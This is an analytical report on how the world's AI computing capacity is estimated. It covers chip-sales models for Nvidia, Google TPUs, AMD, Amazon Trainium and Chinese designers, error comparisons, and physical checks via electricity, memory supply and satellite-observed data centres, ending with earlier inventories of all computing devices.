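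Huang put the revenue from those 4 million Hopper chips at $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch's split of compute revenue assigns Hopper about $126 billion. Rounding and server parts may each explain some of the difference. The model also includes L40 revenue in the Hopper total, but this probably explains little, since one analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023.

The Blackwell comparison is more informative, since nothing in the price notes suggests that prices were adjusted to fit. The model's estimate was 15% below Huang's 3 million. The 95th percentiles for all quarters add up to 2.97 million, so his figure is at the very edge of what the intervals allow, even if every quarter erred in the same direction. Moving the revenue from the 300,000 surplus Hoppers to Blackwell would add only about 210,000 chips, less than half the shortfall. Price probably explains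 the rest. If the model's Blackwell revenue of about $100 billion is right and Nvidia sold 3 million chips, the average price was about $33,000 instead of $39,000. Sales of standalone B200s and B100s, which cost less than the rack versions, would lower the average.

The revenue split and the price are both least certain for new chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping the next generation, Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had booked no revenue from it by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

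### Google's TPUs

Google designed its TPUs for its own data centres, so it had no revenue from selling them until 2026. But it buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer, TSMC. Estimates of TPU numbers therefore start from Broadcom's accounts, which have to be broken down further than Nvidia's.

Broadcom had revenue of $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that 65% to 70% of such revenue comes from custom accelerators and the rest from networking, which implies $8 billion to $8.5 billion for accelerators. The main customers were Google and Meta. Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom, a figure it had to disclose because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on its board. Subtracting that leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, the same reasoning and some analysts'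 estimates point to about $12 billion for Google.

Nobody publishes the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI works it out from the cost of making one. The researchers add up the processor die, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and the assembly and testing of the module. For the TPU v7 this comes to between $4,600 and $5,500. They then allow for Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the selling price left after production costs:

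price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60% and $14,300 at 65%. All three margins are plausible, and the same revenue corresponds to 43% more chips at 50% than at 65%. Broadcom has only hinted at its actual margin. On one earnings call, its chief executive, Hock Tan, firmly rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50%. The bank UBS estimated 55%.

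Epoch's resulting median price for a TPU v7 is $12,000. *The Information* reported the same figure, and one analyst said $13,000. But a semiconductor research firm that agrees closely with Epoch on the prices of three older TPUs put the v7 at $8,000. If that firm is right, the same spending bought 50% more chips than Epoch's median price implies.

The mix of TPU versions Google bought matters even more. At the median prices, $1 billion buys 370,000 v5e chips, with a combined computing power of 74,000 H100e. The same amount buys only 244,000 chips of its successor, the v6e, but they provide 226,000 H100e. Google and Broadcom publish almost nothing about the mix, so the model relies on product announcements and conversations with experts. TPU production seems to switch quickly from one generation to the next, with much less overlap than at Nvidia.

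In January 2026, after experts had commented on the first version of its TPU estimates, Epoch AI revised them to assume faster switches to new generations and lower margins for Broadcom. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5% and their total cost by 3%, but their total computing power rose by 36%.

Product mix also explains the most recent figures. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, with 2 million H100e of computing power. The January table listed about 780,000 TPUs with 800,000 H100e for the third quarter of 2025. If both estimates hold, Broadcom shipped only slightly more chips than a year earlier but 2.5 times as much computing power.

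The average TPU shipped in the latest quarter had a computing capacity of about 2.5 H100e, slightly more than a v7, so the shipments probably included a more powerful chip. This fits CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, which reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the newer TPU 8i in its third fiscal quarter.

The Broadcom method is getting harder to apply as Broadcom adds customers, because outsiders have to guess each one's share of custom-chip revenue. When Google was by far the largest customer, an error about the others had little effect on the estimate. Now Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip as well. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan also expects shipments to two further customers to begin in late 2026, and deliveries under a new Meta order in the second half of 2027.

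Broadcom now also sells complete racks. According to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, the first 400,000 v7 chips for Anthropic are worth an estimated $10 billion in this form. That is $25,000 per chip, about twice the estimated price of the bare module, so dividing rack revenue by the module price would give about twice the actual number of chips.

### AMD

AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips together with revenue from its EPYC server processors. The company said that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, out of $12.6 billion for the data-centre division, and that revenue from its MI300 chips exceeded $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI estimated the other quarters by assuming that Instinct's share of the division's revenue rose steadily from about 30% at the start of the year to 47% at the end.

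There was no such anchor for 2025, and the smooth trend broke. New US export controls blocked a chip that AMD had designed for China, and demand for the MI325X was weak. Instinct's estimated share in the second quarter is 25% to 40%, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion in revenue. The price of an MI325X is also uncertain, at $10,000 to $20,000, so the 90% interval for MI325X shipments that quarter is wide, from 16,000 to 44,000. Its upper end is 2.7 times the lower, compared with 1.4 times for the Blackwell interval above.

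At least one AMD row, for the MI300A, looks doubtful. This chip is for scientific supercomputers, and its largest known order was the 44,500 in El Capitan, a US government machine. According to the methodology, most of these arrived in the second and third quarters of 2024, and sales fell afterwards. Yet the January table shows about 110,000 MI300As for 2024, with the most in the fourth quarter. There were other buyers, but the table still doesn't fit the methodology well.

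This matters little for the world total because AMD's chips came to about 200,000 H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 2.4 million for Nvidia's.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon uses its Trainium chips in its own data centres and rents them out, so again there is no sales revenue to divide by a chip price. The count is based on one sentence in Amazon's results of 5 February 2026, which reported "1.4 million chips landed" for Trainium2.

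Even that sentence needs interpretation. On the earnings call the company said "over 1.4 million", so the true number is higher, though probably below 1.5 million. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running. The statement also seems to describe early February, five weeks after year-end. These problems partly offset each other, and 1.4 million is still the best estimate for the end of 2025, give or take perhaps 10%.

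Before the statement, the estimate was about 2.5 million. It was based mainly on two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi, where satellite images and company statements suggested there were about 1 million Trainium2 chips. To extrapolate to the total, the researchers estimated that these sites held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic accounted for 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. They described the second range as a rough guess.

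The middle of those ranges would place 58% of all Trainium2 chips at the two sites. If Amazon's figure of 1.4 million and the count of 1 million are both right, the real share was about 74%. So analysts probably counted the chips they could see about right, and the error came from scaling up to the rest. A later version of the calculation gave 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million, which does contain Amazon's figure. However, Epoch wrote in a note to the January table that it was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million.

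The numbers of older and newer Amazon chips remain uncertain. Estimates of the earlier Trainium1 and Inferentia chips that Amazon deployed in 2024 range from about 200,000 to 1 million. Each has about 30% of the computing power of a Trainium2, so even a million would provide less than a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's custom chips. For Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, the only useful figure in February 2026 was a year-old forecast of 180,000 chips, and the researchers left it out.

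### Huawei and Cambricon

For Huawei, Epoch AI compares what analysts have said about the Ascend 910B and the more powerful 910C instead of using a revenue model. The analysts disagree with each other.

| Source, for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 |
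| Epoch's choice | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

The Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China, since Huawei had also been using dies from TSMC and imported memory. Of the other figures, the count uses SemiAnalysis's because its work is much more detailed and the rest are single numbers in news reports. That seems fair, but it makes the count depend heavily on one firm.

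The published interval for 2025, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e around an estimate of 530,000, is too narrow to cover the disagreement. Bernstein's mix of chips would come to about 390,000 H100e, well below the lower bound. The Commerce Department's 200,000 chips would come to about 150,000 H100e even if every one were a 910C. The notes to the January table warn that Huawei's unit ranges are "relatively unprincipled" and should not be taken too literally. The gap between the highest and lowest figures is about 2% of the world total, but it would be very large in an estimate of China's own chip production.

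Cambricon is a much smaller Chinese company with much better records. Its annual report says that it sold 117,436 chips in 2025, including cheap chips for small devices. The researchers used the 2024 figures to work out that the cheap chips sold for about 471 yuan ($65) each. These chips brought in 3.39 million yuan in 2025, so Cambricon sold about 7,200 of them. Subtracting them from the total leaves about 110,000 of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's data-centre chip.

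The price of 471 yuan is uncertain because it depends on subtracting the chips Cambricon made in 2024 from the chips it sold, but this hardly affects the result. If Cambricon had sold no cheap chips in 2025, the count of 590s would rise by less than 7%. The 590's speed is probably a bigger uncertainty. At Epoch's figure of 0.26 H100e per chip, all the 590s sold in 2025 amount to about 29,000 H100e, close to what Nvidia sold in a single day that autumn.

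### How large the errors have been

The researchers state an interval to show how wrong they think their estimate might be. In four cases, the estimate can now be compared with a later figure.

| Quantity | Estimate | Later or outside figure | Off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million (Nvidia) | 1.08 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million (Nvidia) | 1.18 |
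| TPU computing power | First version | 36% higher (revised model) | 1.36 |
| Trainium2, to end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million (Amazon) | 1.8 |

The usual factor-of-two interval allows for an error of about 1.5 times in either direction from the median. The first three errors fall within that range, and the fourth falls outside it. Four cases are too few to judge the intervals, and the TPU row compares two versions of the same model, so the true error there could be larger or smaller. Still, the errors are larger where companies disclose less, as one would expect, and Epoch AI itself ranked its Nvidia estimate as the most reliable and its Trainium estimate as the least. Nvidia's intervals are also much narrower than the usual one, and the Blackwell figure fell at the edge of its interval.

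The Trainium2 overcount, the largest error in the table, affected the world total less than the Blackwell undercount. Correcting it removed 1.1 million chips but only about 0.7 million H100e, since each Trainium2 is worth about two-thirds of an H100. The 460,000 missing Blackwells are worth about 1.15 million H100e. The world total of 20 million H100e for the end of 2025 was calculated after the Trainium2 correction. Replacing the model's Hopper and Blackwell counts with Huang's would raise that total by about 0.85 million H100e, or 4%.

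Errors for different companies should partly cancel, which makes the total more reliable than most of its parts. This cancellation is limited because Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the computing power and the price estimates for all its chips share the same weaknesses. If server parts make up more of Nvidia's compute revenue than the price ranges allow for, every Nvidia row is too high.

Two totals can also differ without either being wrong, because they cover sales up to different dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, but its Nvidia figures stopped at 26 October 2025. The two missing months of sales probably account for most of the difference between that total and the later one of 20 million.

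### Chips outside the count

Epoch AI believes the AI chips it leaves out of its count provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Ten per cent of the 2025 total would be about 2 million H100e, and the known omissions amount to far less.

Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips. Most are probably from the first two generations, which have a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Even if each were counted as a third of an H100, which is generous, half a million chips would add about 170,000 H100e. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. But it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in the middle of that year, so it probably sold far fewer. Groq, a start-up whose business Nvidia has since largely absorbed, told investors to expect $500 million of revenue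 in 2025. At $25,000 per H100e, that would correspond to 20,000 H100e.

Together, these make about 440,000 H100e, or 2% of the total, assuming Intel met its target. The remaining companies include Microsoft, which has deployed an unknown number of its Maia chips, and the start-ups Cerebras and SambaNova. For the omitted chips to reach 10% of the total, the remaining companies would need about another 1.5 million H100e between them. At the same price, that would be nearly $40 billion of chips that analysts had overlooked.

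The 10% claim is still a judgement. Epoch AI describes its research on individual companies as "relatively limited and shallow" in most cases, and the claim relies partly on the argument that a chip business as large as AMD's or Amazon's would not have gone unnoticed. Supply data offer a better test, because nearly all powerful AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Epoch has estimated how much of the world's supply of both Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The remaining supply limits how many of these chips all other companies could have made.

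The omitted share may well grow. OpenAI's chip did not exist in quantity at the end of 2025, and Meta's new order with Broadcom is for a gigawatt of chips and networking equipment. A count that still tracked only the current six designers would miss both.

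## Checking that the counted chips exist and are running

A count built from sales includes some chips that have since failed and others that nobody has plugged in yet. Simple formulas give a rough estimate of how many chips are in each group. The count itself may also be wrong, and evidence from electricity, components and buildings provides a partial check on it.

### How much of the stock is old

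Suppose annual shipments, measured in FLOP/s, grow steadily by a factor g each year. The running total of everything shipped then grows by g each year too, so L years ago it was g^(−L) times today's total. Everything in that earlier total is now more than L years old, which gives the rule:

share of all past shipments older than L years = g^(−L)

If every chip lasted exactly L years, this would be the share no longer in service.

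| Yearly growth of shipments | Older than 3 years | Older than 4 years | Older than 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2.3 times | 8.2% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| 1.2 times | 58% | 48% | 40% |

The first row uses the growth rate of total AI capacity since 2022. At that rate, assuming that chips last four years lowers the total by less than 1%. The second row uses Epoch AI's figure for how fast the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grew from 2019 to 2024. With a three-year life, the total falls by about 8%. The third row could describe a consumer device whose unit sales are flat while each year's models are 20% faster. With a four-year life, about half of all the capacity ever sold has been retired.

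An error in the assumed lifetime matters less when growth is fast. Raising the lifetime from three years to five increases the surviving stock by 3% in the first row and by 42% in the last. A rough guess is therefore enough for AI chips while growth stays fast, but an estimate for phones or personal computers needs good data on how long people keep them.

Older chips' share of computing power can shrink quickly as newer chips are added. In Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, provided 62% of the company's installed computing power at the end of 2023 and 21% a year later. Ampere capacity fell only slightly, from 8.8 × 10^20 to 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in FP16, while the capacity of the newer Hopper chips rose from 4.6 × 10^20 to 3.0 × 10^21.

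### How long chips last

Chips' lifetimes vary, which makes the losses larger than the table suggests. The lost share is the average of g^(−T) over all lifetimes T. Suppose growth is 2.3 times a year, half the chips last three years and the other half last seven. The mean life is five years, but the loss is 4.3%, compared with 1.6% if every chip lasted five years, because the chips that fail early come from recent batches, which are much bigger than old ones.

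In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated that failures had removed 7% of the capacity of Nvidia's data-centre chips, or 27% under pessimistic assumptions. The main estimate assumed that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Five years is roughly the geometric mean of two very different results for chip lifetime.

Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 Nvidia GPUs in the Titan supercomputer for six years and found a mean time between failures of 2.9 years per GPU. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) reported 268 GPU-related failures among 16,384 H100s during 54 days of Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, or about one failure for every nine years of GPU operation.

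Epoch treats both numbers as lower bounds on a chip's lifetime because many failures don't permanently disable the chip. But 54 days is too short to show how chips age, and an H100 that rarely fails in its first year could still wear out in its fifth.

A 7% loss from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would be 1.4 million H100e, and a 27% loss would be 5.4 million. Both are probably too high for that date, because the stock grew faster in 2025 than in the years those percentages are based on. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retirements from its sales count because it considers them too minor. That is reasonable for the central estimate, but a 27% loss would be too large to ignore.

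Owners may also retire working chips when newer ones would do more with the same electricity. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, finds that earlier generations were used to train frontier models for about four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips, which Nvidia had begun shipping three years earlier. Chips no longer used for frontier training can still be used for inference or resold, so four years is closer to a minimum working life than an average one.

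Resale creates a different problem for cluster-by-cluster counts, because the same chip can be counted twice. Epoch AI used the formula above to put an upper limit on that error. If chips stay in their first data centre for three years and capacity grows 2.3 times a year, second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of the total.

### Delivered but not yet running

The same formula gives the share of chips still waiting for installation, which rises with faster growth even as the share of old chips falls. If chips take d years to start running after delivery, those delivered in the last d years are not yet running, and their share of the total is 1 − g^(−d). At growth of 2.5 times a year, a three-month delay leaves 20% of all chips idle and a six-month delay leaves 37%. At 1.2 times a year, a three-month delay would leave only 4% idle.

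These shares roughly match the earlier estimates that 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. On most assumptions, correcting for the delay therefore changes the estimate for AI chips more than correcting for retirement does.

There is little direct evidence about its length. In the February 2025 study, Epoch AI assumed three months, based on what it called "loose priors", and also tried one month and six. The estimated growth rate stayed between 2.3 and 2.4 times a year, but the estimated total ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The assumption therefore matters little when studying trends but does matter when estimating how much capacity is running today.

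For some finished chips, this delay has not even begun. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China once the US government allowed it. They amount to 3.5% of the world total in H100e, but a count based on sales leaves them out. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 list $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at production cost, and attributes 70% to 80% of inventory to GPUs. If those GPUs were all B200s, which cost about $6,400 each to make, there would be around a million. The H200s presumably make up a good part of the actual stock.

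A count can avoid some of this confusion by giving each stage its own figure. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's index, lists each owner's Nvidia GPUs as deployed, installing or announced. Adding the three figures would mix existing hardware with announced chips that may never arrive.

### Electricity

Every running chip needs power, so the count can be tested by estimating how much power the chips would need. For each type of chip, Epoch AI multiplied the number sold by the thermal design power (TDP), roughly the most electricity the chip can draw continuously. It then added the results and multiplied by 2.5 to allow for the rest of the server, networking, cooling and losses in power distribution. By this estimate, the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW), close to the peak demand of New York State. The chips alone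 would need 12 GW, or about 600 watts each.

The multiplier is uncertain. Epoch AI's notes on its sales data put facility power at roughly twice chip TDP, which would give 24 GW. Its data-centre researchers instead estimate that the computing equipment draws 1.74 times as much power as the chips alone, and that the whole facility's peak draw is 1.2 times that of the equipment at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. That would give 25 to 29 GW.

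All these figures are derived from the sales count, so they are a check on it only when compared with separate evidence of how much power AI data centres have. Epoch AI has identified 96 sites with a total capacity of 19.6 GW, including 15.1 GW for computing equipment. Another version of Epoch's page lists 99 sites with a total of 20.4 GW.

Those sites are from the second half of 2026, when the chip count had roughly doubled. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance per watt of leading systems rose by a factor of 1.34 each year. If the second 20 million H100e were 1.34 times as efficient as the first, all 40 million would need about 52 GW. The known sites have nearly 40% of this.

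The comparison limits how far the count can be too low. If the count were less than about 40% of its present size, the known sites would have more power than all the counted chips could use, so some chips would have to be missing from the count. An overcount is much harder to detect, because the surplus chips could be in buildings that nobody has identified. It would be noticeable only if the counted chips needed more electricity than the industry could plausibly get.

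The gigawatt figures in such comparisons measure different things. The 15.1 GW figure covers computing equipment, while the 19.6 GW figure covers whole facilities and is 30% higher. Average consumption is only 60% to 80% of capacity, because chips stand idle and operators take equipment down for maintenance. Sites with 20 GW of capacity would therefore use 12 to 16 GW on average, and someone comparing metered electricity with a total based on TDP could wrongly conclude that many of the chips didn't exist. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports more than 23 GW of data-centre capacity under construction worldwide, none of which was running chips yet.

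A site's power capacity is also a poor guide to its FLOP/s. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts (MW) for computing equipment and about 1.02 million H100e. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has more power, 1,037 MW, but only 818,000 H100e. Abilene has 57% more computing capacity per megawatt because it uses different chips.

### Components

Production further up the supply chain also limits how many chips can exist. A leading AI chip needs a logic die cut from an advanced silicon wafer, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to join the two. Few companies can supply any of these. TSMC usually makes the wafers, and the HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The packaging is mainly a TSMC process called CoWoS. If the counted chips would have needed more wafers, HBM or packaging than the world produced, the count must be too high.

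Epoch AI made this comparison for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The researchers multiplied the number of chips by the parts in each one, allowed for chips that fail during manufacture, and added those that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. They also moved the demand back in time, since a chip uses its memory and packaging about eight weeks before shipment and its wafer about ten. (The *FAQ* for the same data says twelve weeks for wafers. This shifts some demand between quarters but has little effect on a whole year.)

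The supply figures are also estimates. TSMC reports its revenue from each generation of wafers, which Epoch divides by an assumed price to estimate the number of wafers. For the most advanced type, revenue of $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025 at $20,000 a wafer gives about 400,000 wafers, compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 385,000. Across the four quarters of 2025, Epoch's figures were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. For packaging, Epoch assumed linear growth between analysts' year-end figures, from 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. For memory, it relied on the size of the market in dollars, about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

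The share of supply that the counted chips used limits how many more chips could exist.

| Component | Share of supply used by the four designers in 2025 | How much higher the true number of chips could be |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Over 90% | About 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | From 80% to over 90% | 10% to 25% |
| Advanced logic wafers | 11% to 12% | More than eightfold |

The packaging figure is a range because Epoch AI has published two figures. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four designers used nearly all the packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then 80% to 85% as TSMC expanded. A separate Epoch AI analysis gives over 90% for 2025 as a whole. The wafer figure is almost useless as a check, because phones, personal computers and networking equipment use most of those wafers.

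Memory is the best of the three checks. It would catch the error of counting Nvidia's 3 million Blackwell packages as 6 million. Even if each of the extra 3 million had only the 141 gigabytes of an H200, they would have needed $6.3 billion of memory at $15 a gigabyte. That is 18% of the 2025 market, which had less than 10% to spare. But the check would have missed the overcount of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips, because with about as much memory each as an H100, they would have needed only $1.3 billion of it, or 2.5% of two years' supply.

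Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it. If the true number of chips were somewhat lower than the count, the calculation would assign more memory to other buyers. This could hide only a limited overcount, because the memory makers were selling all they could produce and few other large buyers were left in late 2025. US export controls had closed off most of the Chinese market, and Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used nearly all the supply in the second half of the year.

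The model's results seem to reflect real events. In the last quarter of 2024, 38% of the memory supply had no identified buyer among the four designers, according to Epoch AI. That share would be worth about $2.9 billion. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory then, ahead of the export controls, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated $1.4 billion of it to China in December.

In Epoch's 10,000 Monte Carlo runs, 2025 demand for memory exceeded supply about 5% of the time, and demand for packaging almost never did. Any error in the chip counts, such as one caused by a wrong price for the B200, also affects these runs. The estimate covers only manufacturing, so it can't show whether a chip ended up in a data centre or a warehouse, since it uses the same amount of memory either way.

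### Buildings

A large AI data centre is hard to hide, because its chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually has to stand outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a public database of these sites based on satellite images and permits. The researchers learn of a site from news or company statements, then look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Images from different dates show when each building got its roof and cooling units. Permits for the diesel generators often give their number and size.

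To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI first works out how much power the cooling equipment could support:

power for computing equipment = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computing equipment ÷ (TDP per chip × 1.74)

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from the number and size of the fans. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW.

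Most estimates are less accurate than that. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's figure. Where the researchers had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it, but they had tuned the model partly on the same cases. They expect a power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. The model's first estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

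Converting power into a chip count adds more uncertainty. Some owners disclose their chips, but the researchers usually infer the type from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how much this assumption affects the estimates. The site had 237 MW for computing equipment and an estimated 199,000 H100e in September 2026. Epoch expects 395 MW and 904,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity would grow to about four and a half times its 2026 level while power grew by only two-thirds, and the difference comes almost entirely from assumptions about newer chips.

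The database has grown quickly. At the end of March 2026 it contained 5.2 million operational H100e. Epoch AI divided this by the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025 to get a coverage of 26%. By September the database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

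These percentages say less about the sales count than they seem to, because the count is the denominator. If sales were actually lower, the same buildings would represent a higher percentage, and nothing would look wrong until it passed 100%. What the buildings do provide is a floor. At least 5.2 million H100e had power and cooling in March 2026, give or take the errors in each site. (The table published with that analysis has a row called "TEST for cooling quantities" that repeats the figures for Omaha. If it got into the total, it added about 1%.)

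It is also unclear where the rest of the chips are. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and acknowledges that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside. Permits are often unavailable outside the United States. Estimating the total from the visible sites is also risky, as the Trainium2 overcount showed.

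Outsiders can repeat only part of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images in its model, but sells the model to companies instead of publishing it.

### The 2025 list of AI supercomputers

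Pilz and colleagues made an earlier attempt to find the chips by searching published company announcements, lists of supercomputers and records of well-known AI models. They found just over 500 AI supercomputers that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. A system qualified if, when it opened, it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus with 200,000 chips, so a new system with the same kinds of chips needed about 2,000 of them.

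Despite its length, the list captured only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The 86 sites of September 2026 covered a much larger share, partly because sites had become enormous and partly because satellites can photograph unannounced ones. Google, for example, uses many TPUs but rarely says where they are, so the 2025 list contained few of them. The newer database has more than a dozen Google sites.

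A list with such low coverage cannot give a world total by itself, but it can show which chips operators use. In a February 2025 study, Epoch AI priced the Nvidia chips in known clusters and found that they accounted for only about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre chip revenue. It then scaled up each quarter's total to match the revenue, assuming that unknown clusters had the same mix of chips as known ones. This gave an estimate of 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s in FP16 for the end of 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.6 × 10^21 to 4.7 × 10^21.

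That assumption about the mix is hard to test. The researchers left out the largest cluster in each quarter and got almost the same total, so the result doesn't depend on any single site. But this check wouldn't reveal a general difference between hidden and public clusters. If owners mostly announce their newest systems, for instance, the known clusters will contain too large a share of new chips, and the total in FLOP/s will probably be too high.

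### Which errors the checks would catch

The table tries the three physical checks on five possible errors.

| Error in the total | Electricity | Components | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwells counted as 6 million | Probably missed: adds about 8 GW or more | Caught: too little memory existed | Missed: coverage just looks lower |
| 1.1 million Trainium2 chips too many | Missed: adds under 2 GW | Missed: 2.5% of memory supply | Missed, unless Amazon discloses more |
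| H100e doubled by using sparse speeds | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Delivered chips treated as running | Caught only with metered data for whole sites | Missed | Partly caught at known sites |
| Failed chips still in the count | Caught only with metered data for whole sites | Missed | Missed |

The mistake in the third row, a wrong speed copied from a specification sheet, is the hardest to catch because the checks measure watts, gigabytes and cooling fans, which don't depend on the copied figure. The site database would not reveal it either, since its H100e figures use the same specifications as the sales count. Only a careful reading of the data sheet, or a benchmark on a real chip, would find it.

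Failed chips are almost as hard to detect. A hall where a tenth of the GPUs have failed looks the same from above as one where they all work, and researchers notice new clusters more easily than ones that have gone offline. Operators know how many chips they have replaced, so regular figures from even a few large operators would narrow the 7% to 27% range more than any satellite image could.

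## Inventories that tried to count every computing device

The counts so far cover only data-centre AI chips. To estimate the capacity of all the world's computers, researchers also have to include phones, personal computers, game consoles and the processors inside household appliances. The usual method is an inventory. They list the kinds of device, estimate how many of each are in use, multiply each number by the speed of an average device, and add up the results:

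total capacity = sum over all kinds of device of (devices in use × average speed)

In the best-known attempt, *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), Hilbert and López tracked 60 technologies, most of which store or transmit information, from 1986 to 2007. They estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007. An instruction is one basic step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, so it is not the same as a FLOP.

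Mobile phones show how the multiplication works. In the 2011 paper, Hilbert and López counted 3.4 billion phones in 2007 and estimated their combined capacity at 3.7 × 10^17 instructions per second, or about 110 million per phone. A new phone that year would have been faster, but many people still used older ones, so the researchers built up each year's stock from the devices of earlier years, each with the speed typical of its own year.

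"The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information" drew on 1,120 sources. About 300 of them covered computing, including manufacturers' specifications, the TOP500 list and processor speeds collected by enthusiasts. The paper filled gaps between years by interpolation. For countries without data, it used one standard profile for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and another for the rest.

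### What the inventory found

Hilbert and López divided computers into two groups. General-purpose computers are those whose users decide what to compute: personal computers, consoles, phones, servers, supercomputers and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers do a fixed job inside another machine. The table gives the capacity of both groups in instructions per second.

| Year | General-purpose | Leading devices | Application-specific (sample) | Leading devices |
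|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0 × 10^14 | Pocket calculators (41%) | 4.3 × 10^14 | Microcontrollers (90%) |
| 1993 | 4.4 × 10^15 | Personal computers and servers | 1.8 × 10^16 | Microcontrollers |
| 2000 | 2.9 × 10^17 | Personal computers (86%) | 1.5 × 10^18 | GPUs |
| 2007 | 6.4 × 10^18 | Personal computers (66%) | 1.9 × 10^20 | GPUs (97%) |

By 2007 game consoles had 25% of general-purpose capacity, phones 6%, and servers and mainframes only 3%.

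The abstract of the 2011 paper gives the growth of general-purpose capacity as 58% a year, a doubling every 18 months. This figure is per person, and total capacity grew by 61% a year because the population was also growing. Growth was uneven, with a peak of 88% in 1998.

In *How much of the global information and communication explosion…*, Hilbert (2014) split the 61% annual growth into an 8% increase in the number of general-purpose computers and a 49% increase in their average speed. Over 21 years, these rates produce about five times as many computers, with an average speed more than 4,000 times as high. An inventory's speed figures therefore go out of date much faster than its device counts.

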